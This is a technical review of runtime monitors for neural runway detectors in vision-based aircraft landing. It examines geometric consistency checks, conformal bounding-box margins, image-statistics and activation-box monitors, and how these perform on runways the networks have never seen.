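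The two spare measurements correspond to the angle between the runway's sides and the ratio of its length to its width. If the camera's properties are known, any convex four-sided outline could be the image of a parallelogram. The outline's eight coordinates determine the parallelogram's position and orientation relative to the camera, as well as its angle and ratio. A runway has right angles and a ratio that is on record, so the monitor in effect checks both against known values. It cannot check overall size, which a single camera cannot measure.

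A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a system that handles many images a second. The networks ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. At 30 images a second, a threshold of 9.21 would produce a false alarm about every three seconds if errors in successive images were independent. A follow-up study, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), allows one false alarm in 100,000 images, which raises the threshold to about 23.

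### The printed rejection rule

In the text of their 2025 paper, Valentin, Katz and colleagues compare *T* with a threshold derived from the desired false-alarm rate and raise an alert when *T* exceeds it. Their printed algorithm instead calculates the chi-squared probability density at *T* and rejects the prediction if this density is *above* a threshold between 0 and 1. With two degrees of freedom, the density is ½ *e*^(−*T*/2), which is highest when the corners fit perfectly. The printed rule would therefore reject good predictions and accept bad ones, as this comparison with a density threshold of 0.005 shows.

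| *T* | Sound predictions with a larger *T* | Density at *T* | Rule in the text | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.303 | accept | reject |
| 5 | 8.2% | 0.041 | accept | reject |
| 12 | 0.25% | 0.001 | reject | accept |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.00002 | reject | accept |

The most likely explanation is that "pdf" (the density) is a typo for "cdf" (the cumulative probability, or the share of sound predictions with a smaller *T*). The cumulative probability at 9.21 is 0.99, so rejecting values above 0.99 gives exactly the rule in the text. A typo would also explain why the threshold ranges from 0 to 1, since this density never exceeds 0.5. In the follow-up study, Bruvik and colleagues reject a prediction when the size of the residuals exceeds a threshold taken from the cumulative distribution, which supports this reading.

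### Results on familiar runways

Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained three standard networks on images from the first LARD dataset. They compared Soft Argmax with an ordinary output layer that predicts coordinates directly.

| Network | Average error, ordinary layer | Average error, Soft Argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

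They used the smallest network, ResNet18, for the other tests. Its error ranges were close to calibrated but slightly too narrow, so the paper suggests widening them by about 20%. Errors 20% larger than predicted would multiply *T* by 1.44 and raise the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 9.21 from 1% to about 4%. Widening the ranges removes these extra alarms but makes the test less sensitive to real faults. The paper gets this trade-off backwards, recommending slightly wide ranges on the grounds that they keep the test sensitive but cause more false alarms.

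To test the monitor, the researchers calculated *T* for the validation images, and its distribution closely matched the theoretical curve. They then simulated a failure they had seen in one image, where the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. For every validation image, they kept the network's predictions and moved the recorded far end 184 metres further away, which creates the same kind of mismatch. The values of *T* with and without this change were clearly separated. The researchers give no miss rate and do not break the result down by distance.

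The monitor should detect a misplaced far edge much more reliably when the aircraft is close to the runway. Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera with images 4,000 pixels wide, one kilometre from a runway that is 50 metres wide and three kilometres long. The far edge of the runway is about 92 pixels wide in the image. If it were predicted 184 metres too close, it would be about 96 pixels wide and 13 pixels lower. A slightly different altitude and pitch can explain the lower position, so only the four extra pixels of width count as a mismatch. If each coordinate has an error of one pixel, this mismatch is about three standard deviations. *T* would then exceed 9.21 in little more than half of the images, and 23 in about one in twenty. At six kilometres, the same misplacement would make the far edge less than one pixel too wide, and the monitor would accept nearly every such prediction.

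This is a rough calculation for a different camera, and the error ranges in the LARD experiment varied from image to image. Still, it makes the clear separation surprising, particularly because the 2025 system loses detail when it shrinks runways that don't fit into its crop.

The experiment also provides little evidence about new airports. Valentin, Katz and colleagues split LARD's training images at random. (They report an 80/20 split, but their counts of 10,093 and 1,261 images do not match it.) The images show only 32 runways, with about 450 images of each, so a random split puts nearly every runway in both sets. The pixel errors, the calibration and the distribution of *T* were therefore all measured on runways that were also in the training set.

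A 2026 study by Valentin and colleagues provides some evidence on less familiar runways. They trained a newer type of network on *LARD 2.0*. Its median corner error was 1.3 pixels on training images and 1.9 on test images, and the mean rose from 1.6 to 4.4. The dataset puts training and test airports in separate halves, so part of the increase probably comes from unfamiliar airports, though ordinary overfitting and differences in the images may also contribute. Valentin and colleagues attribute the high test mean to runways that were hidden or partly out of the frame. They do not report *T* for these images, and calculating it would be the obvious next test of the geometric monitor.

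The pilot also cannot rely on the error ranges to widen when the network sees unfamiliar data. Klushyn and colleagues tested their error ranges on a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, that differed from the training data. The corner detector failed in several frames, and the predicted ranges did not consistently reflect this. They explain that the ranges come from errors on familiar data and leave out the uncertainty that unfamiliar data brings. The same explanation applies to new airports, although this test involved fog.

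### What the check would catch at an unfamiliar airport

The geometric check never compares an image with the training data, so at an unfamiliar airport it can raise an alarm only if the network's errors make the predicted corners inconsistent with the runway's known shape.

The check most easily catches errors that don't fit the runway's known shape. A network might mistake the junction with a taxiway for one of the near corners, or draw its corners around a stretch of road with quite different proportions. When the aircraft is close to the runway, no camera position would fit such corners well. The check could also catch a general loss of precision. If the errors became three times as large as predicted but stayed independent, *T* would be nine times as large on average and would exceed 9.21 in about 60% of images.

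The check misses errors that are consistent with another plausible aircraft position. Suppose the runway has pale edges that blend into sand, and the network's predicted corners consistently make it 3% too narrow. With Bruvik and colleagues' camera at six kilometres, the near edge would shrink from 61 to 59 pixels and the far edge from 41 to 40. The best-fitting position would be about 200 metres too far away, and the remaining mismatch would add less than 0.1 to *T*.

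Valentin, Katz and colleagues warn in their conclusion that the monitor gets worse as the corners' pixel errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the projected corners can match the predictions exactly, making the fault impossible to detect. This is a serious limitation for geographic shift because one network marks all four corners in the same image, so an unusual surface or surroundings can easily push them in related directions. Daedalean's networks showed such a consistent bias on runways missing from their training data.

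Parallel runways are a more obvious problem. If a network marks the corners of the wrong runway and both runways have the same dimensions, the check doesn't detect the error, and the estimated position is off by the distance between them. Valentin and colleagues report that airports with parallel runways account for about 64% of the images in *LARD 2.0*. They painted a small coloured block in the corner of each image to tell the network which runway to mark, and they suggest that a real system could supply this information separately.

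Other sensors can make the check stricter. An airliner's inertial system measures its orientation, which leaves only the three position coordinates to estimate. Four corners then give five degrees of freedom, and the threshold for 1% false alarms becomes 15.1. The monitor could no longer fit a misplaced far edge by adjusting the pitch. The corners' vertical positions would also help determine the distance, reducing the error in the narrow-runway example.

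### How large can an undetected error be?

Bruvik and colleagues extend the 2025 work by calculating a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the protection level is larger than the error that the landing can tolerate (the alert limit), the system declares itself unavailable. For each direction, the protection level is

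*PL* = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*.

*g* is the position error that the worst kind of fault causes per unit of mismatch, and *λ* is the largest mismatch that the check could miss with an acceptably small probability. The second term covers ordinary noise and is the standard deviation *σ* of the estimated position times a factor *k* that depends on the accepted risk.

With four corners, errors of one pixel and an accepted risk of one in 100,000, the bound along the flight path was over 400 metres at one kilometre from the runway and over 700 metres at two. These bounds are too large to be of much use for landing. Supplying the orientation from another sensor reduced the bound at two kilometres to below 140 metres. Marking 30 points along the runway instead of four corners reduced the bound at one kilometre to below 26 metres.

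These numbers depend on assumptions that may not hold at a new airport. With four corners, Bruvik and colleagues' guarantee covers faults in only one corner at a time. The other three corners provide six measurements, just enough to determine the position and orientation, while two accurate corners would provide only four. The 184-metre error in the earlier experiment displaces both far corners, so the guarantee does not cover it.

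Bruvik and colleagues also assume that each corner prediction fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000, which makes the chance that exactly two of the four fail in the same image about six in 100 million, small enough to ignore. But at an airport that the network handles poorly, several corners could easily fail together. They acknowledge that satellites have a record of past faults for estimating such probabilities, while neural networks have none. Their results come from simulation, and they plan to test the method on LARD images.

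More points along the runway would make random errors and isolated faults easier to detect. They would not help detect a bias that shifts all the points to fit a different aircraft position, because the shifted points would still match the runway's known shape.

A monitor that examines the network's internal features might catch some of the errors that geometric checks cannot. Valentin and colleagues propose one that breaks the embeddings of image patches into 512 recurring patterns. The monitor classes patterns as related to the runway if they appear about equally often in images from four sources (X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps), and otherwise as related to visual style. A simple classifier then decides from the patterns present whether to trust the prediction. The classifier needed only 34 patterns, about 78% of them related to the runway, to reach the AUROC of 0.96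 mentioned earlier.

The images this monitor had to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the test shows that it can recognise a missing runway. A new airport does have a runway, and the same patterns may well appear there even if the network places the corners badly.

### Conformal prediction for the runway box

The geometric check also depends on the earlier stage that finds the runway and crops the image. If the crop cuts off one corner, the remaining three give six measurements for six unknowns, so some position will normally fit exactly and *T* will be zero even if the corners are wrong. This can happen at any distance. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) describes the same loss of redundancy on final approach, when corners leave the frame or something hides them, and proposes detecting the runway's lines as well.

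In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou and colleagues protect this stage with conformal prediction, which enlarges each predicted box by a margin measured on calibration images where the runway's true position is known. In each image, they measure how far the runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box. They then choose a margin for each side that is large enough to cover most of these errors.

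Suppose the accepted failure rate *α* is 30%. The box fails if any of its four sides fails, so each side is allowed a quarter of that rate, or 7.5%. With 999 calibration images, the margin for the left side is the 925th smallest of the 999 left-side errors. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it exceeds the margin is then at most 75 in 1,000. Adding the chances for the four sides gives at most 30%, so the enlarged box contains the runway with a probability of at least 70%. This requires no assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors.

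Zouzou and colleagues applied this method to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, trained on synthetic LARD images. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the box size.

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
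| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceed the 70% target, probably because dividing the failure rate among the sides is cautious. This is a substantial improvement, because the original boxes overlapped the runway well but very rarely contained all of it. The enlarged boxes were on average only 11 to 16% longer and wider than the originals.

A guarantee of 70% is far too weak for landing, and a stronger one needs much more data. For a failure rate *α*, the method needs at least 4/*α* − 1 calibration images, because otherwise the required rank is higher than the number of errors in the list. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had used all 2,315 of their test images for calibration, they could not have guaranteed a failure rate below about 0.17%.

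The guarantee is also only an average over all the images. A detector could cut off the runway on every approach to three airports in ten and still meet the 70% target if it succeeded everywhere else. Zouzou and colleagues appear to have calibrated on 80% of LARD's test images and checked the result on the remaining 20%. Most of the test runways were new to the detectors, which makes the test harder than a random split of the training data. But if the 80/20 split was random, the same runways appeared in both parts, so the experiment does not show whether the margins hold at another airport.

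Exchangeability fails at a new airport because the new images all come from one place that was not in the calibration data. If snow along the runway makes the detector stop 15 pixels short of the left edge, and the margin is 12 pixels, every box on that approach will miss part of the runway, with no sign of the error in the output. Dario and colleagues class conformal prediction as a monitor that discards overly uncertain outputs, but these margins are a fixed number of pixels or a fixed percentage for every image. They do not grow at an unfamiliar airport, so they cannot serve as an alarm.

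Calibrating on one random image from each of many runways that the detector has never seen would partly repair the guarantee. If the next new runway comes from the same population, its image is exchangeable with the others and the argument works again. But the calibration set would be much smaller, because each runway would contribute only one image. LARD's 79 synthetic test runways could support a failure rate no lower than 5%, and a rate of 0.1% would take about 4,000 runways, roughly four times as many as *LARD 2.0* contains. Even then, the guarantee would cover only runways like those in the calibration set, so calibrating on the world's busiest airports would not extend it to a remote airstrip.

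## Thales, ONERA and LAAS: three monitors tested on 79 new runways

Dario and colleagues, at the electronics company Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and LAAS, a computing laboratory in Toulouse, tested three quite different monitors attached to one runway detector. Their main test uses 2,212 images of 79 runways, none of which appears in the training data. Neither Daedalean nor the Airbus and Stanford group reported how its monitor behaved on runways that the network had never seen.

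Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what each one examines. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, usually with other sensors. An OOD monitor examines only the network's input. An OMS monitor examines the network's internal values or its output. Much of the literature calls a method "OOD detection" even when it reads the network's internal features. They object that a strange internal value can come from a strange image or from a network misreading an ordinary one, and it is impossible to tell which from the value alone. Under their scheme, Daedalean's ensemble and the geometric check on the runway's corners are both OMS monitors.

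Their experiment runs one monitor of each kind in this order: a position check (ODD), an image-statistics check (OOD) and a box check on the network's last layer (OMS). An alarm from any of them rejects the image. In this design, the image-statistics check is the one that should notice an unfamiliar airport in clear daylight.

### The detector and the position check

The detector is YOLOv5-n, the smallest member of a family of fast object detectors. Dario and colleagues started from 12,212 of LARD's synthetic training images and compared the recorded position and attitude of each with LARD's approach cone, which allows, for example, at most 4 degrees of sideways deviation and 10 degrees of roll. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, were inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest. The share is low because LARD's generator adds random noise to the middle of each permitted range, so some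 values fall outside it. If each of the six parameters fell outside its range just 7% of the time, independently of the others, more than a third of the images would break at least one limit.

They then split the rest by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. This avoids the weakness of the random split in the corner-detector experiment by Airbus and Stanford.

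Each test image contains exactly one runway to find. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.7. This is fairly strict, since a box of the right size that is off by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height scores 0.81/1.19, or about 0.68. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws any wrong box. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images.

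The position check assumes that satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude, and it rejects any image taken from outside the cone. It does not verify the other conditions of the operational design domain, such as clear weather, because LARD does not record them. It also has no information about which airport is in view.

### Four numbers for a whole image

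The image-statistics check follows a design from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe and test in flight. Their application is an air taxi that must not land while people are standing on its landing pad. A network searches for people in images from a downward-facing camera, and a monitor reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

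- Brightness is the average grey level of the pixels divided by 255, the largest possible value.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, scaled in the same way. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, it equals −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8. An image of a single grey has entropy 0, and one split evenly between two greys has 1/8.
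- The edge value is the share of pixels at which a filter for abrupt changes in grey level gives a result above a fixed limit.

DLR chose these four based on an interview with experts on environment perception. The monitor computes them for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each of the four. This is a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose height at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1), where *a* and *b* set its centre and width. Engineers then cut off the extremes, where the network had too little training data to be reliable. If brightness in the training images averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the fitted curve has *a* ≈ 44 and *b* ≈ 54, and cutting 1% from each end leaves a permitted range of about 0.34 to 0.57. A snow-covered scene at 0.7 would fall outside it.

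Checking each number against its own limits can miss an unusual combination. If bright training images are nearly always pale, an image that is both bright and strongly coloured may pass every check and still resemble nothing in the training set. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average training image and accounts for how the four numbers vary together. Dario and colleagues used only the separate limits, rejecting an image if any number fell outside its range.

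The German flights took place in October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt. A six-rotor drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images, with mannequins in place of people. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 of the images by hand. In these, 74% of the detector's boxes were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. On images taken inside the intended limits (20 to 50 metres of altitude, at most 10 metres per second, the camera within 10 degrees of vertical), the figures rose to 96% and 87%. The drone flew at 80 metres on one flight and with its camera tilted by 45 degrees on two others. A check on flight conditions is worthwhile when an aircraft strays this far outside its limits.

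The four image statistics had a much narrower test. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent adhesive tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a single threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. This is good evidence that counting edges can detect a badly blurred lens, but the test provides no evidence about unfamiliar places because every flight was over the same airfield.

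Torens and colleagues instead use a geofence, a boundary on the map checked by satellite navigation, to keep the aircraft where the background is known. They point out that training on images of people on grass does not prepare a model well for finding people in a city. For a landing system, the equivalent of the geofence is the list of approved airports.

### Boxes around the last layer

The third monitor checks the values computed inside the network, using a method from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019). As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron. For a layer near the output, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value that each neuron takes across the training images. These ranges form a box, and at runtime the monitor rejects an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range.

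In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, four training inputs of one class give two neurons the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. An input with values (0.45, 0.50) passes, and one with (0.60, 0.48) does not. The check takes very little compute and memory, since it stores only two numbers per neuron, and it never rejects an input used to build the box.

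A box can also contain a lot of empty space. A box drawn around (0, 0) and (1, 1) accepts (0, 1), although no training input came near that point. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this as a precision problem. The usual remedy, which Henzinger and colleagues already used, is to group similar training inputs and draw a smaller box around each group.

Smaller boxes produce more false alarms, so design choices still affect the false-alarm rate even though the method has no threshold to set. If a group holds 1,000 training inputs and a new input is of the same kind, a given neuron's value has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the recorded range. With 50 independent neurons, at least one would leave its range for about 10% of ordinary inputs. Real neurons are partly correlated, which lowers the figure.

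Dario and colleagues applied the method to each runway box that the detector draws, using the values in the last layer before the output. They built the monitor only from correct detections, as advised by Guérin and colleagues, who had found that wrongly classified training images are often outliers and stretch the monitor's boxes. In Guérin's experiments, leaving these images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

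### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

To compare monitors that work so differently, Dario and colleagues adopt three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the original definitions, engineers score the consequences of each prediction for the whole vehicle, once for safety and once for progress with the mission. Safety Gain is the average improvement in the safety score when the monitor is added. Residual Hazard is the average safety shortfall that remains compared with an error-free network. Availability Cost is the average loss in the mission score. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

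Calculating such scores requires a model of everything that happens after the prediction. Dario and colleagues simplify by treating each image as independent and each error as equally serious. The measures then become shares of the test images:

- Safety Gain (SG) is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual Hazard (RH) is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts.
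- Availability Cost (AC) is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects.

In the original version, Safety Gain can be negative because an unnecessary rejection can itself cause danger. The simplified version counts every rejected error as a full safety gain and a needless rejection only as lost availability. This difference matters for an aircraft 100 metres above the ground, where the danger of a needless rejection depends on what the aircraft does next. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that evaluate the whole system by simulating the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The simplified measures are easier to obtain, since anyone can compute them from a labelled set of images.

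### Results on the new runways

The table gives the published results, in percent, for the 2,212 images of new runways. The last three columns follow from the others. The share of images rejected is SG + AC, the share of rejected images that are errors is SG / (SG + AC), and the share of accepted images that are errors is RH / (1 − SG − AC).

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Rejected | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
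|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | – | 20.2 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 19.9 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 37.7 | 18.1 |
| Position + image statistics | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Position + box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Image statistics + box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
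| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 23.8 | 17.7 |

The three monitors have about the same Safety Gain, since each removes about a fifth of the errors. But Safety Gain alone doesn't show how good they are, because a monitor can always increase it by rejecting more images, and even one that rejected images at random would have a positive Safety Gain. A random monitor is therefore the natural baseline. About 20.2% of the images it rejected would be errors, the same as in the whole test set, and the images it accepted would be no more reliable than the full set.

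The image-statistics check is barely distinguishable from random rejection. It rejected about 422 images, of which 91 were errors. Rejecting 422 images at random would catch 85 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The position check is hardly better, catching 102 errors compared with 92, give or take 8, for random rejection. The uncertainty is larger than these standard deviations because images of the same runway resemble one another and so are not independent trials.

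Only the box check clearly did better than chance at catching the network's errors on new runways. It caught about 88 errors, where random rejection would have caught 47, give or take 6. The error rate among the images it rejected was 37.7%, nearly twice the rate in the whole set. The check still missed four out of five errors.

Together, the three monitors catch about as many errors as unrelated monitors would. Separately, they catch 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors, so if they picked their errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 51%. The actual figure is 48%, and rejecting images at random at the same rates would have come close to it. Dario and colleagues note that the monitors' gains nearly add up when combined, and take this as evidence that the monitors are complementary, each addressing a different threat, but unrelated monitors would produce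 the same pattern. Adding the position and image-statistics checks to the box check rejects a further 30% of all images but lowers the error rate among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

The position check results also differ from those of the German flights, where staying inside the intended conditions made a great difference. This is probably because the German team deliberately flew far outside the limits, while LARD's random noise puts most of its stray images only slightly outside the cone, where the detector works about as well as it does inside.

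There is also a simpler monitor that the experiment did not include. The detector's precision (the share of its boxes that are correct) was 0.869, and its recall (the share of runways it found) was 0.781. With one runway per image, this implies about 1,990 boxes, some 260 of them wrong. The detector erred on about 447 images, so on at least 187 of them it drew no wrong box, which can only mean that it drew nothing. These silent misses make up more than 40% of the errors. The rule "reject the image if the network draws no box" would therefore have a Safety Gain of at least 0.085, almost twice that of the best single monitor in the table, and an Availability Cost of zero. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since a recall of 0.781 means that the detector missed 21.9% of the runways, which is more than the 20.2% of images counted as wrong. The discrepancy does not affect the argument.)

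A silent miss is also the least misleading kind of error, because a system that receives no box has no position to follow. The box check examines the values of each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when there is no box. It evidently accepts these images, since otherwise its Safety Gain would also be at least 0.085. Counting only errors that could mislead an aircraft, the box check probably performs rather better than the table suggests. The published figures do not allow the same correction for the other two monitors.

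### Results on fog, blur and noise

In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues digitally altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three severity levels. The position check is left out because the alterations don't change the recorded positions. The table gives the other two monitors' rejection rates and the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong, rounded to whole percentages. If a monitor rejected images at random, its "errors among rejected" column would match the "detector wrong" column.

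| Alteration, level | Detector wrong | Statistics: rejected | Statistics: errors among rejected | Box: rejected | Box: errors among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28 | 81 | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Brightness 2 | 45 | 98 | 45 | 22 | 59 |
| Brightness 3 | 61 | 100 | 61 | 30 | 68 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 25 | 34 | 21 | 14 | 40 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42 | 100 | 42 | 21 | 45 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 62 | 100 | 62 | 28 | 46 |
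| Fog 1 | 24 | 40 | 22 | 13 | 40 |
| Fog 2 | 26 | 79 | 25 | 14 | 40 |
| Fog 3 | 29 | 95 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 14 | 35 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 39 | 19 | 31 | 17 | 36 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 41 | 72 | 40 | 19 | 44 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 32 | 100 | 32 | 15 | 25 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 18 | 20 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 82 | 100 | 82 | 13 | 36 |

At the highest level, the image-statistics check rejects nearly all images, except under frosted blur, where it rejects 72%. This is very useful because the detector is wrong on as many as 82% of these images. But the same check did no better than chance on unfamiliar runways, so its success here doesn't show that it guards well against unfamiliar input in general.

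Within each row, however, the check still does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Errors are about as common among the rejected images as in the row as a whole, and sometimes rarer. The check detects that the picture has changed, which is useful to the extent that the change harms the network, and that link can be weak. In moderate fog, the detector's error rate rises only from 20% to 26%, but the check rejects 79% of the images, and the detector was right on three out of four of those. With frosted blur at the middle level, the error rate nearly doubles to 39%, but the check rejects 19% of the images, the same share as without blur.

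The box check beats random rejection under fog and added brightness but does much worse than random under noise. At the middle level of noise, the detector is wrong on 60% of the images, but only 20% of the images the box check rejects are errors. The silent misses would explain this, since heavy noise probably makes the detector draw no box on most images. The check can then raise an alarm only on the few images that still get a box, and those boxes are more often right than not. Dario and colleagues say that whatever disturbs a network also degrades a monitor built on its internal values, and they recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before running the box check. Their results for noise and defocus blur support this advice.

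### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch, not by how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In their view, researchers used OOD detection as a proxy for finding errors because they believed that a network handles correctly whatever its training data contain.

Besides simulating a perfect OOD detector, they tested whether the proxy at least identifies the best monitor. They used three familiar datasets of small pictures, showing objects or house numbers, and paired each with nine kinds of OOD images. Three were sets of new classes, three were computer alterations (brightness, blur and coarser pixels), and three were sets of adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 trials. In each trial they scored six monitors on detecting the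 OOD images and on detecting the network's errors. They then compared the monitors in pairs with a statistical test for consistent differences.

The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the target was errors or OOD images. On errors, the box monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six and caught the largest share, but it did not stand out on OOD images. The benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the network's last layer before computing a score, were also clearer on errors. An engineer who picked a monitor from published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one.

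Guérin and colleagues' argument applied to landing systems only by analogy, because none of the 27 OOD datasets involves a change of place. The runway experiment does involve one, and its results favour their argument. On new runways, the check that looks for signs of error did better than chance, while the check for unfamiliar images did not. The comparison is imperfect because the check for unfamiliar images used image statistics, which are about the crudest measure of familiarity available. Scores based on feature density in large pretrained networks might follow the detector's errors more closely.

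Three of the four researchers who argued against OOD detection, including Guérin, also co-wrote the runway study. In it, Dario and colleagues defend the image-statistics check as following a precautionary principle. The check rejects abnormal images whether or not the network handles them well, and they consider the loss of usable images acceptable because conditions such as heavy noise are rare.

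The image-statistics check needs only images, without labels or a network. Engineers could approve it once and keep it when they retrain the detector, whereas a box monitor must be rebuilt for every new version. A fault that corrupts the image also cannot disable the check in the way that noise seems to disable the box monitor.

Guérin and colleagues' claim that it is easy to measure how well a monitor finds errors holds only where labelled images exist. A precautionary check does not depend on anyone having already seen the errors that will arise at a new airport.

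Availability Cost is also a slightly unfair measure of the precautionary check. It counts every correct answer that the monitor rejects as a loss, as if the aircraft could have used it. But if a quarter of the answers in moderate fog are wrong and nothing on board can tell which, the correct ones are of little use either, and rejecting the whole group may be sensible. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this reasoning, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on the set falls below an agreed level. They put it aside because it describes sets, not individual images. However, the images from one airport form a natural set, and a warning that the detector's error rate there is too high would be close to what a pilot wants to know.

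These points make a good case for precaution when abnormal-looking images also have a high error rate, as they do under severe noise and blur. They don't justify the image-statistics check at new airports, where it rejected a fifth of all images for almost no gain in safety. The error rate was 21.5% on the rejected images and 19.9% on the accepted ones.

One possible reason is that the four statistics describe the whole picture, and for most of an approach the runway is a very small part of it, so they mostly reflect fields, water, roofs and sky. Daedalean's experiment with selective blurring suggested that its networks relied mostly on the runway itself. If this detector does too, the check was measuring changes in scenery that had little effect on detection. This is a guess, which could be tested by computing the statistics only for the area around the predicted box.

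### No familiar runways for comparison

The image-statistics check also fails if judged as a way to detect new places, because it accepted 81% of the images, all of which show runways new to the detector. But its 19.1% rejection rate is some sign that it responded to differences from the training images. It should reject at most about 8% of images like those in training if its limits cut off 1% of the training images at each end of each of the four curves and the beta curves fit well.

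The test images from outside the approach cone do not account for this, because the check still rejected about 18% of those inside it. Possible explanations include the new places themselves, a poor fit at the ends of the curves, and differences in how LARD's makers generated the training and test images, such as the times of day they chose.

Dario and colleagues cannot decide between these explanations, since they did not run the monitors on new images of the 22 training runways. The five validation runways were also missing from the training set, so there is no familiar group to serve as a baseline for the 19.1%. The detector's error rate on new runways might likewise be 20% because the runways are new, or because a small detector trained for 20 rounds is wrong on 20% of strictly judged images anywhere.

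The comparison would be easy to make. The code is public, and LARD offers about 290 usable images of each training runway. Holding back a tenth of them from training would yield about 640 images of familiar runways that the detector had not seen. If the check rejected 5% of those images and 19% of the images of new runways, it would be responding to new places, even if that did little to help find errors.

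Separate results for each runway would also help. The 447 errors could be spread evenly over the 79 runways, at five or six each, or they could come mainly from 15 or 20 runways where the detector fails almost completely. A monitor that identified those runways would be far more useful than the averages suggest, while one that raised its alarms evenly across all runways would be less useful. The published averages are consistent with either.

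The images also limit the conclusions, because all of them are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio in clear daylight. LARD's test set also contains 103 frames of real landings, but Dario and colleagues left them out because they had trained their detector only on synthetic images. Bougacha and colleagues note that tools based on satellite maps cannot simulate clouds or changing weather, and that LARD's first version includes unrealistic approaches. The second experiment adds fog and blur to finished images, but only those of the new runways, so it does not show whether bad weather is harder to handle at an unfamiliar airport than at a familiar one.

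Fog also violates the stated operational design domain (ODD), which requires clear weather. Under the paper's classification, the ODD monitor should detect fog, but the one in the experiment checks only position and attitude. A visibility reading from the airport's weather report might detect fog with far fewer false alarms than a count of edges.

*LARD 2.0* would permit a better test because some of its images come from flight simulators, which can produce different weather. A researcher could hold back images of the training airports, as above, and run the monitors on familiar and unfamiliar airports in clear weather and in rain.

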